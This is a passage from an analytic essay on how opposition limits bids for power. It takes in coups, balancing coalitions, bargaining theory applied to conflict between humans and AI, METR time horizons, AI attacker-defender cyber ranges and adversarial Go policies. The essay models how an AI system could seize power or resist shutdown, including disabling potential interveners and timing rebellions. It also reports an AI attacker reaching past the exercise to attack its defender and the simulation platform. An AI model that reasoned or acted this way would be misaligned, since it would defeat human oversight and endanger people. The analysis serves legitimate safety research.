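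Correlation can work against the planner too. Hutchins and colleagues described how analysts use recurring clues, such as an email address or a piece of code, to link separate intrusions to one group. Suppose a group runs five operations of 12 steps each, with a 2% chance of discovery at each step. Each operation has a 0.78 probability of staying hidden if the five are unconnected. If the discovery of one exposes the others, that probability falls to 0.30, the same as for a single operation of 60 steps.

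Investigators who become suspicious look harder. If the hazard is 2% per step for the first 30 steps and 5% for the next 30, the plan stays hidden for all 60 with probability 0.12. The hazard can also rise without anyone becoming more alert, because old traces remain. If each step leaves a record, and each record has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan in that step and in each later one, the plan stays hidden for 30 steps with probability 0.63 and for 60 with probability 0.16. A constant hazard that gave the same probability at 30 steps would give 0.39 at 60. In both examples, discovery is a greater obstacle to long plans than the survival formula implies, but only if people keep the records and somebody eventually reads them.

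## What retaliation costs a bid for power

A plan can continue after its opponents discover it. If a company's owners find out who has been buying their shares, the bidder can still make an open offer. How much the discovery harms the bidder depends on how the owners respond. They might do nothing, block that one move, or try to stop the bidder from ever making another. A drug developer whose experiment fails loses the time and materials that went into it, but people who fail to overthrow a government may lose their freedom or their lives.

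### Losing the chance to try again

Suppose a project has 30 steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds 80% of the time. If failures do no harm and the planner can try each step up to three times, all three attempts fail only 0.8% of the time, so the project succeeds with probability 0.992³⁰, or 79%. If the first failure ends the project, an equally skilled planner succeeds with probability 0.8³⁰, or 0.12%.

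Greater skill makes up for much of this loss. A planner who gets each step right 98% of the time completes all 30 at the first attempt 55% of the time. But without second attempts, the required reliability rises faster as plans get longer. To complete 30 steps half the time, a planner with three attempts at each step can fail in at most 28% of attempts, and a planner with one attempt can fail in at most 2.3%. For 300 steps, the limits are 13% and 0.23%. Losing the extra attempts therefore makes the tolerable failure rate 12 times lower for the shorter plan and 57 times lower for the longer one, as the stronger reading of "harder" requires.

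The calculation exaggerates the difference, partly because it assumes that a second attempt at cooperative work is as likely to succeed as the first. People and programs often fail because they don't know how to do something, and then they fail again. If half of the failures come from steps the planner can't do, three attempts at each step raise the chance of completing all 30 to only 4%.

It also assumes that every failure in a contest brings retaliation. A mistyped password usually has no consequences, but a column of tanks that gets lost on its way to the presidential palace can expose a coup. Suppose the planner can repeat a step as often as necessary, but each failure has a 10% chance of provoking a response that ends the plan. All 30 steps then succeed 48% of the time. If that chance is 50%, they succeed 3% of the time.

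### Which side has only one attempt

The best-known argument about single attempts concerns people trying to control AI, rather than an AI trying to gain power. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that people will get only one attempt at making superhuman AI safe, because a serious enough failure would leave nobody able to correct it. He and Nate Soares expect humanity to lose control of such AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' summary (2025) of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

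One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Engineers could not reach it, but they had designed it to accept new software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. A way of correcting mistakes helps only while it still works, and the same is true of a plan to retrain or shut down a misbehaving AI.

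Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along much of its border after the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where French commanders had expected the dense terrain to hold up an invasion for days. France had many chances to win individual battles, but after losing the war it could not extend the fortifications and fight again. Yudkowsky called it a fallacy to infer from the many small clashes that France could retry the whole war.

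A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the German invasion was also a single attempt, and it worked. Having one attempt makes preparation more important, but both sides may have only one, and one of them often wins. Readers also disagreed about how much people could learn from failures that do not destroy them. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had denied only that such learning would be enough.

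Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, tied the idea to the moment when an AI system first has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people rely on the system's motives and cannot correct a mistake about them. Before then, people can learn from failed bids, so they can have several attempts while retaliation limits the AI to one. Carlsmith added that people may not know when the moment has arrived. The AI may not know either, and it cannot easily find out without risking exposure.

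Retaliation against one system does not prevent attempts by others. If each of 17 independent bids has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, even if retaliation destroys every system that fails. Carlsmith considered the timing of such bids. If two AI systems escape human control within days of each other, people may have to deal with both at once, whereas a gap of six months may give them time to deal with the first before the second escapes.

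### Coalitions against the strongest

A bid for power can also unite people who would otherwise have competed with each other. Suppose, in the ratio formula for contests, that a planner makes an effort of 2, each of ten opponents makes an effort of 1, and *m*, which sets how much an advantage in effort counts, is 3. If the ten opponents each try to win for themselves, the planner wins with probability 2³/(2³ + 10 × 1³), or 44%. If they pool their efforts, the planner's probability of winning falls to 2³/(2³ + 10³), or 0.8%. Pooling matters this much only because *m* is large. If *m* is 1, the planner wins 17% of the time either way.

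Political scientists call such joint resistance *balancing*. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the standard explanation. No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own survival. When one state threatens to dominate, the others tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side could turn on them after winning. Power therefore tends to return to a balance even if no state wants one for its own sake.

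Stephen Walt amended this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. How threatening a state seems depends on its total resources, how close it is, how well equipped it is to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. This explains why so many countries sided with the United States against the weaker Soviet Union after 1945. If Walt was right, a power-seeker who looks harmless can grow a long way before provoking resistance, whereas Waltz's theory implies that growth alone provokes it.

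Much of the evidence for balancing came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked at eight other cases, which together cover more than 2,000 years and include the ancient Near East, Rome, India and China, and found no general tendency towards balance. In China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had allied against Qin several times, but their alliances kept falling apart, partly because Qin made separate deals with the members.

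Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about a review of four books, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory but might be consistent with a weak one. A coalition against a would-be ruler is therefore a serious possibility, but the ruler's potential victims can't count on one forming.

Free-riding is one reason opponents may not unite against the planner. In the example with ten opponents, once nine have joined forces, the tenth lowers the planner's chance of winning only from 1.1% to 0.8% by joining them. It bears the full burden of its own effort, while most of that small gain goes to the others, so it may prefer to stay out. If several opponents reason this way, the coalition may never form.

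Opponents may also recognise the danger too late. If the planner fights them one at a time, it beats the first with probability 89%. It beats all ten in turn with probability 83% if it adds each defeated opponent's strength to its own, and 31% if it gains nothing from its victories. Ancient conquerors often had trouble governing and taxing what they seized, which limited how fast they could grow. An AI system that could run copies of itself on captured computers might have less trouble.

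The planner can also reward opponents for changing sides. If four of the ten join it, each side has an effort of 6 and the planner wins half the time. If a fifth joins, it wins 73% of the time. Each opponent has to guess what the others will do, and if enough of them expect the planner to win, they may join it and so make it win. Carlsmith thought that, similarly, if one AI system openly rebelled, others might join in the hope of sharing the spoils, even if they had never communicated with it.

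Existing institutions would give humans the start of a coalition against a rebellious AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, pointed out that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and that police and courts enforce owners' rights. An AI that killed a chief executive to avoid being shut down would face reprisals from many more people than the company's staff. Salib and Goldstein inferred that an AI expecting this would have reason to disable everyone who might intervene. The prospect of a coalition can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed but also larger.

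### What coups show

Coups are the bids for power that researchers have counted most carefully. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove their country's leader. Just under half of these attempts, 227 of 457, succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses a later version of the data, gives 245 successes up to 2024. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so the totals may change.

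A success rate of one half seems too high if opposition is supposed to make taking power exceptionally hard. The rate is that high partly because it counts only plots that reached an open attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which also records conspiracies that ended earlier, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% if only open attempts count and 41% if conspiracies count too. Including undiscovered plots that were abandoned would lower it further. On the other hand, some recorded conspiracies may never have existed, since governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse to arrest rivals.

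People also tend to attempt a coup when they expect it to work. Suppose that 1,000 groups of officers want to take power, and that 100 of them have a 55% chance of success while the other 900 have a 5% chance. If only the 100 try, the recorded success rate is 55%, although it would be 10% if every group tried. Fear of punishment stops the weaker groups from trying, so they don't appear in the data. The recorded rate therefore reflects how well plotters choose their moment, and is a poor guide to the chances of anyone who merely wants power.

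Most plotters also start from a position that outsiders lack. By Powell and Thyne's definition, they already belong to the state, and many of them command troops, know the leader's movements and have colleagues who owe them favours. They gained much of their power before the coup, through years of ordinary, legal promotion. An AI system without a comparable position would have to acquire one first, although Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people already in such positions could use AI to seize power.

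Singh (2014), in *Seizing power*, treated a coup, once it begins, as a *coordination game*, in which each player's best choice is to do what the others are doing. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting their own army, so they support whichever side they expect their colleagues to support. Plotters who can make it look as if they are already in control are much more likely to succeed. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, a study of ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, and data on 471 attempts worldwide.

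This is why plotters so often seize the main radio station. A broadcast works like the incident that sets off Schelling's mob, because every officer knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* connects Singh's argument to research on such common knowledge. The plotters do not have to defeat the whole army if they can persuade it that resistance has already failed. In the example with ten opponents, they would try to win over the first four or five before the rest could organise.

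Singh compared coups by top officers, middle-ranking officers and ordinary soldiers, and found that those from lower ranks fail more often. He argued that this is because lower-ranking plotters find it harder to coordinate the rest of the army. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that loyalty can matter more. In one of Singh's cases, middle-ranking officers who supported the government arrested the plotters. If officers have preferences of their own, a convincing broadcast may not be enough to win them over.

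Three coup attempts in late 2025 show how much the response can vary. According to DW, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to do so in Benin, all within eight weeks. ADF Magazine reported that regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened on the side of Benin's government. Coups are usually too fast for this sort of coalition to stop, because foreign governments need time to decide and to move troops, but a bid for power that took three years would give them that time.

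Punishing failed plotters does not end coups either. Those plotters seldom get to try again, but others with the same ambition make their own attempts. Proto Thema's *A Renewed Wave of Coups in Africa?* lists 17 attempted or successful coups in Sudan since 1950, the most in Africa, and 11 in Burundi.

### When both sides would prefer a deal

The threat of retaliation may also prevent a fight from starting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen when both sides know that fighting will consume lives and money. Both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever result the war would produce.

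In his example, two sides have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking everything. Each therefore expects $30 from fighting (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. In general, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be what war costs A and B as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. This *bargaining range* widens as war becomes more destructive.

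The prospect of a damaging fight therefore gives both sides a reason to make a deal, but the deal may itself transfer power. An AI that would probably lose a fight may still gain a great deal because it can do damage. Suppose an AI system has only a 10% chance of defeating its opponents, but they would lose 40% of what they have by fighting. They would be better off giving up anything less than half. Whether the system can obtain that much depends on whether they believe it would attack, since a fight would harm it too.

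Fearon gave two main reasons why bargaining fails. One is that each side has information the other lacks and a motive to exaggerate its strength. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war over $100, and no split can satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50%. Japan had better intelligence about both armies but could not use it to convince Russia, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts and a detailed explanation would have revealed the Japanese plan.

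In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein expected this problem to be unusually severe between humans and AI. A system's score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into its chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides may also interpret the same evidence differently. Some people may think of AI systems as tools that could never fight back, and so estimate their own chance of victory at 100%.

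### Promises that neither side can trust

Fearon's other explanation is that the sides may agree on their chances but be unable to trust each other's promises. He compared them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot.

How much this matters depends on the advantage of surprise. Suppose a war costs each side 20% of the prize, and that A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first but only 30% if B does. A expects 55% from a surprise attack (75% minus 20%), and B expects 50% (70% minus 20%). Each side needs at least that share to refrain from attacking, but the two shares add up to 105%, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. Secrecy protects a bid for power from discovery, but by making surprise possible it also makes a settlement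 harder to reach.

Shifts in power cause a similar problem even without surprise. In an invented example, humans and an AI system have $100 to divide in each of three years. A war costs each side $20, and the winner keeps all the money from then on. Humans would have a 70% chance of winning a war in the first year, but only a 20% chance after that.

- If humans fight now, they expect 0.7 × $300 − $20, or $190.
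- If they wait, the AI can expect 0.8 × $200 − $20, or $140, from fighting next year. It has no reason to accept less, so humans can count on at most $60 of the remaining $200.
- Even if the AI gives them the whole $100 this year, humans end up with no more than $160, so they do better to fight now.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans $200 and the AI $100 over the three years, since the AI expects only $70 from a war now. But the AI would have a reason to break that deal as soon as it became stronger. Robert Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several such bargaining failures, including wars over territory that would make its owner stronger.

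Goldstein thought AI would cause such shifts in power, because more computing power and data make systems more capable, sometimes abruptly, and because AI systems may improve themselves. Some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. An AI system that agreed to let people install an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people would be weaker in those negotiations if they agreed to let the system improve itself. Goldstein suggested limiting increases in AI capabilities, partly to make agreements easier to keep.

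Salib and Goldstein described the situation under present law as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In their model, each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's:

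| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are invented, but their order follows from assuming that a company has reason to replace an AI that does not fully share its goals, and that the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein also noted that the company would benefit from shutting the system down, while much of the risk of retaliation would fall on everyone else.

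In this model, threatening an AI with further punishment has no effect, because it already expects its owners to shut it down. A system that can achieve nothing by cooperating loses nothing by making a bid with a 1% chance of success. If it could achieve 20% of its aims by cooperating, the bid would need a better than 20% chance of success to be worthwhile. Even if retaliation makes a takeover very unlikely to succeed, it may not deter an AI that has nothing to lose.

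Salib and Goldstein therefore proposed giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could not enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue, but they could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new medicine. Over many years, these trades might be worth more to both sides than anything they could seize.

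If trade adds 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace in the table, peace is worth 5,500 and a surprise attack only 5,000, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where peace is stable only as long as each side trusts the other to keep it. Repeated dealings alone do not create this trust because, as Fearon pointed out about the gunslingers, a dead victim cannot retaliate in the next round.

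AI systems might trust each other more easily than humans do. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs could bargain among themselves using credible commitments that humans cannot make. If so, they would be better than humans at holding a coalition together.

Salib and Goldstein limited their argument to moderately powerful AI systems, which might escape human control but would take a real risk by trying. Weaker systems can be switched off, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from retaliation and nothing to gain from trade. Goldstein also made an exception for much stronger systems in his own paper, observing that nobody uses a theory of war to explain why people step on ant-hills.

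## AI systems tested with and without an active opponent

Goldstein's complaint about multiple-choice tests applies to most tests of AI systems, because hardly any include someone who is trying to make the system fail. METR's time horizons, the usual evidence that AI systems can do long tasks, come from tasks in which nobody works against the system. Computer security offers a closer comparison, because researchers have tested the same AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender.

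### What time horizons measure

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, described METR's original method. They collected 170 tasks, ranging from one-second decisions to software projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled people attempted most of these tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total, and the typical time of those who succeeded became the task's length, *t*. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. From the results, Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon *h* and a slope *β* for each system, so that its chance of completing a task is

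*p* = *hᵝ* / (*hᵝ* + *tᵝ*).

This is the ratio formula for contests, with the system's horizon replacing the planner's effort and the task's length, *t*, replacing the opponent's. Unlike an opponent's effort, *t* is fixed.

The horizon is also set at a lower success rate than many contests require. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a system completes 80% of the time are only a fourth to a sixth as long as those it completes half the time. If the figure is a fifth, *β* is about 0.86. To have an even chance of completing a 30-step plan without retries, a planner can have at most a 2.3% chance of failing at each step. On this curve, a system with a 12-hour horizon is that reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes or less. This extrapolates beyond the data, since Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure success rates as high as 95%.

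Repeated attempts help less than the horizon suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again would have made a difference only on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that were long enough. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others (METR, 2026).

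In November 2026, METR published measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. The systems still did worse than people at work that requires judgement and has no answer a computer can check.

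The horizons' growth rate is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in those completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If opposition makes a task harder by a fixed factor, it does not delay AI systems for long at the current pace. A factor of 4 adds about seven months, and a factor of 32 adds 18 months. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the delays would be 14 months and almost three years. Opposition gives people much more time only if the factor is very large, grows with the length of the plan, or rises as the defenders' own AI improves.

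### An opponent as one kind of messiness

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than most work. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that might make real tasks harder for AI systems, and gave each of their longer tasks one point for every factor it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

One of the factors is whether the task involves competing against agents or programs that actively exploit the system's weaknesses. This is close to the definition of an adaptive opponent, although a program could exploit weaknesses without changing its behaviour. Other factors resemble the effects of opposition, including whether the situation changes while the system does nothing, whether the system would have difficulty returning to the starting point, and whether a fairly weak human worker would be likely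 to make an early mistake that permanently lowers the result. A secret bid for power would probably have all of these features.

Each additional point of messiness lowered success rates by about eight percentage points, relative to what the task's length predicted. This is an average over all kinds of messiness, and having an opponent adds one point to a task's score, the same as lacking automatic scoring. Five tasks involved writing code that could withstand an adversary, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer systems were much better at defeating an opposing strategy. But they also listed as a limitation that no task required competing with people or other agents. Their data therefore cannot be used to measure how much harder an opponent makes a task.

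Systems improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. If opponents affected systems the way other kinds of mess do, they would lower success rates without slowing improvement. But an opponent with access to the same technology might become harder to beat as systems improve, while most kinds of mess do not get worse for that reason.

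One small experiment suggests that what people find difficult is a poor guide to what AI systems will find difficult. Kwa and colleagues took a task that required finding a fact in a collection of files, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed a hint about which document to look in. These changes increased the time people needed from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%, because the hint had led it to search for the wrong words. The belief that opposition makes projects harder comes from human experience, so researchers have to measure separately how much harder it makes them for AI.

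Another comparison suggests how much defenders may gain from knowing their own institution. On a handful of problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR's horizons are mostly based on how long tasks take people who are new to the work. An AI system with an eight-hour horizon might therefore face defenders who could do the same work on their own systems in less than two hours.

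### Attacks on undefended networks

Longer tests of hacking use *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives results for two of them. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

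The attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI describes both networks as undefended. Nobody responds to alarms, so an attacker that sets one off can carry on. If each of the 32 steps carried a 2% risk of discovery, and discovery ended the attack, Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60% to about 31%. At a 5% risk per step, it would fall to about 12%. These risks are hypothetical, and AISI wrote that its evidence does not show how the models' abilities would carry over to defended systems. It was adding active defences to its ranges.

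The results show that AI systems can carry out a plan with dozens of dependent steps when nobody interferes. AISI also tested models on shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. If systems like these fail against defended networks, the length of the plan alone is unlikely to be the reason.

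### The same attacker with and without defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, placed AI defenders in such networks and compared the results with undefended runs. The attacker in every defended run was Claude Opus 4.6, the model for which Cotra gave a horizon of about 12 hours. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on a company's own computers.

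The first comparison used two simulated networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, in sessions of an hour. The attacker scored by capturing flags, markers on the target machines that prove it got in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried three ways of deploying the defenders:

| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
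| One defender, on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's introduction describes a fall from 100% to zero on both networks, but the detailed results show that, with no defender present, the attacker captured only two-thirds of the flags on the larger network.

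A defender on a single machine achieved little on the larger network because the attacker could use other machines with the same weaknesses. In one run, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defence. In another, the defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached. The defender could adapt in both runs, but it could not affect most of the attacker's plan. Giving one defender control of every machine stopped the attack completely, and with Opus 4.6 as the defender this cost $1.31 for the 30-machine network.

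The second comparison used two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs training for military and government clients. One simulated a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. Here, the measure was how many machines the attacker took over completely:

| Exercise | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
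| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None | 22 h 18 min | 16, including machines outside the original 15 |
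| Healthcare provider and agency | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that the Opus 4.6 defender reduced the number of captured machines from 11 to 6 (45%) in the first exercise and from 16 to none in the second. Both reductions are less impressive when the individual runs are compared. One of the undefended attacks on the technology company also captured only six machines, after several workstations crashed. In the second exercise, the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to capture 16 machines, while the defended runs lasted less than seven hours. The first undefended session was about as long as the shorter defended run and captured three machines, so over similar periods the number fell from three to none.

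The longer attack time on the technology company's network is better evidence of a defender's effect. The attack took almost three times as long against Opus 4.6 as in the faster undefended run, but the attacker still gained control of the whole network's accounts.

### Preparing and responding

The defenders succeeded partly by removing openings before the attacker could use them. On the 6-machine and 30-machine networks, a defender in control of every machine could finish its main security changes within 15 minutes, and often sooner. Without a defence, the attacker took 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag. On the larger network, the defenders removed the openings by blocking connections so thoroughly that nobody could reach the servers.

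Protecting a real company that way would hurt its business, because its customers could not reach the servers either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the flags the defender protected and what it cost to run, but deducted nothing for lost service. A blocked connection is also just a passive obstacle once it is in place. A third set of runs, in which the defender secures the network and then leaves, would show how much its continued presence adds.

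The clearest response to an attack came in the exercise with the healthcare provider and the government agency. In this run, the Opus 4.6 defender was an adaptive opponent. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried several ways around the block over the next six hours, but all of them failed.

But alias2-mini got the same result in that exercise without noticing the attack. It put its blocking rules on its own computer, where they protected nothing, and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because the organisations already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. So a result of zero is weak evidence that an opponent's responses stopped the attack, unless the record shows what the opponent did.

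In the technology company's network, both defenders responded but lost. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords for the network's accounts but left the monitoring system poorly protected. The attacker found a new administrator password in that system's record of the changes. Schelling warned that a secret choice is worthless if the opponent can find a record of it, and here the warning applied to the defender.

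The smaller model noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But it never changed the passwords, and in the fourth hour it accidentally locked itself out of its own computer. The attacker captured 11 machines, as many as in the better undefended run. The attacker won despite being discovered early because the defender could not respond effectively, whereas the survival formula for secret plans treats discovery as the end of the plan.

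### How far the results apply

The defenders had large advantages. They received administrator passwords and full descriptions of the networks, while the attacker had to discover the layout. In the CYBER RANGES exercises, the defenders also started 30 minutes earlier. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues considered the unequal information realistic, since organisations know their own networks. In one trial, which they later corrected, the attacker and the defender shared a computer. The attacker found the passwords in the defender's instructions and got past all its protections, so the defence depended heavily on keeping that information from the attacker.

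When a defender blocked it, the attacker sometimes turned to targets outside the exercise, including the defender's computer and the platform that ran the simulation. The researchers had to forbid this explicitly, so their results describe a contest with rules, which is closer to a lawsuit than to a real bid for power.

The attacker's behaviour also favoured the defence. Although told to avoid attention, it made thousands of login attempts and set off thousands of alerts. The researchers concluded that they had probably overestimated how well defenders would detect a more careful intruder. The attacker's lack of stealth also supports the claim that ability at uncontested tasks is poor evidence of ability against opponents. Opus 4.6 could take over large networks when nobody was watching, but it had not learned to do so quietly, and stealth brings no advantage on an undefended range.

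There were so few runs that luck could have had a large effect on the results. On the two smaller networks, the attacker captured nothing in eight combinations of network, defender and deployment, with one result for each. Even if the attacker had a 31% chance of capturing something in each combination, it would fail in all eight about 5% of the time. The number of flags captured within each run adds little independent evidence, because a weakness shared by several machines can yield many flags at once.

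Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others for CYBER RANGES. They reported alias2-mini's failures in detail, but their conclusion that it is a competent defender is more favourable than its results in the technology company's network justify. They attributed its failures there to instructions written for Opus 4.6, without testing whether better instructions would have helped.

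On the two smaller networks, though, alias2-mini protected almost exactly as many flags as Opus 4.6 did. It was a far weaker attacker, having captured no flags on eight undefended networks where Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164. A defender can therefore hold off a more capable attacker if it only has to close known openings on machines it controls. The defender lost that advantage when it had to judge which openings mattered. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Balassone and colleagues, in which AI agents attacked and defended in simpler contests and neither role had a statistically significant advantage.

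None of these experiments tests whether the effect of opposition grows with the length of a plan, which is the stronger reading of "harder". Testing that would require attacks of several lengths, each run with and without a defender. Even among attacks of similar length, the slowdown varied. On the technology company's network, one defender made the attack take about three times as long and another made hardly any difference. On other networks, the attacker made no progress before the session ended, so those results put no upper limit on the slowdown.

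One observation suggests how delay could do more damage to longer plans. In sessions of more than eight hours, the attacker accumulated more information than the model could process at once. Its software then summarised the earlier work but lost passwords and other findings, so the attacker repeated steps it had already completed. A defender could cause this loss merely by slowing the attack. The researchers reduced the problem by having the attacker save its findings in files, so it may be a temporary weakness of these systems rather than a lasting effect of opposition.

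### An opponent trained against one system

The defenders in these networks had not practised against the particular attacker they faced. Research on the board game Go shows how much an opponent can gain from practising against a particular adversary. Go programs learn by playing against themselves, and the best have been much stronger than any human player for years. Any weakness they show against an opponent therefore can't be explained by experience only with cooperative tasks.

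In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was stronger than any human, but amateurs could easily beat the new program. It won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious mistakes that its usual opponents had never exposed. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo and other leading programs without a computer's help.

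The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which Elo ratings cannot represent. KataGo beats the best human players, those players would easily beat the program that Wang and colleagues trained, and that program beats KataGo. A high rating shows that a system beats the opponents it has met, but gives much less information about how it would do against an opponent who has studied it for weaknesses. Wiener's remark that a chess player is governed by his worst moments also applies to programs far stronger than any player he knew.

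Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences against this weakness: a version of KataGo already trained on positions of the kind that had defeated it, another version they trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a Go program they built with a different type of neural network. Some withstood the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with variations on that attack.

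A power-seeking AI system might have similar weaknesses, and the people opposing it could look for them if they had a copy to practise on, as the company that developed it usually would. But the opponents in the Go experiments played enormous numbers of games against a copy of the program that never changed, and they could measure their progress after each one. People would have few chances to practise against a system that kept changing or had cut off their access to its copies.

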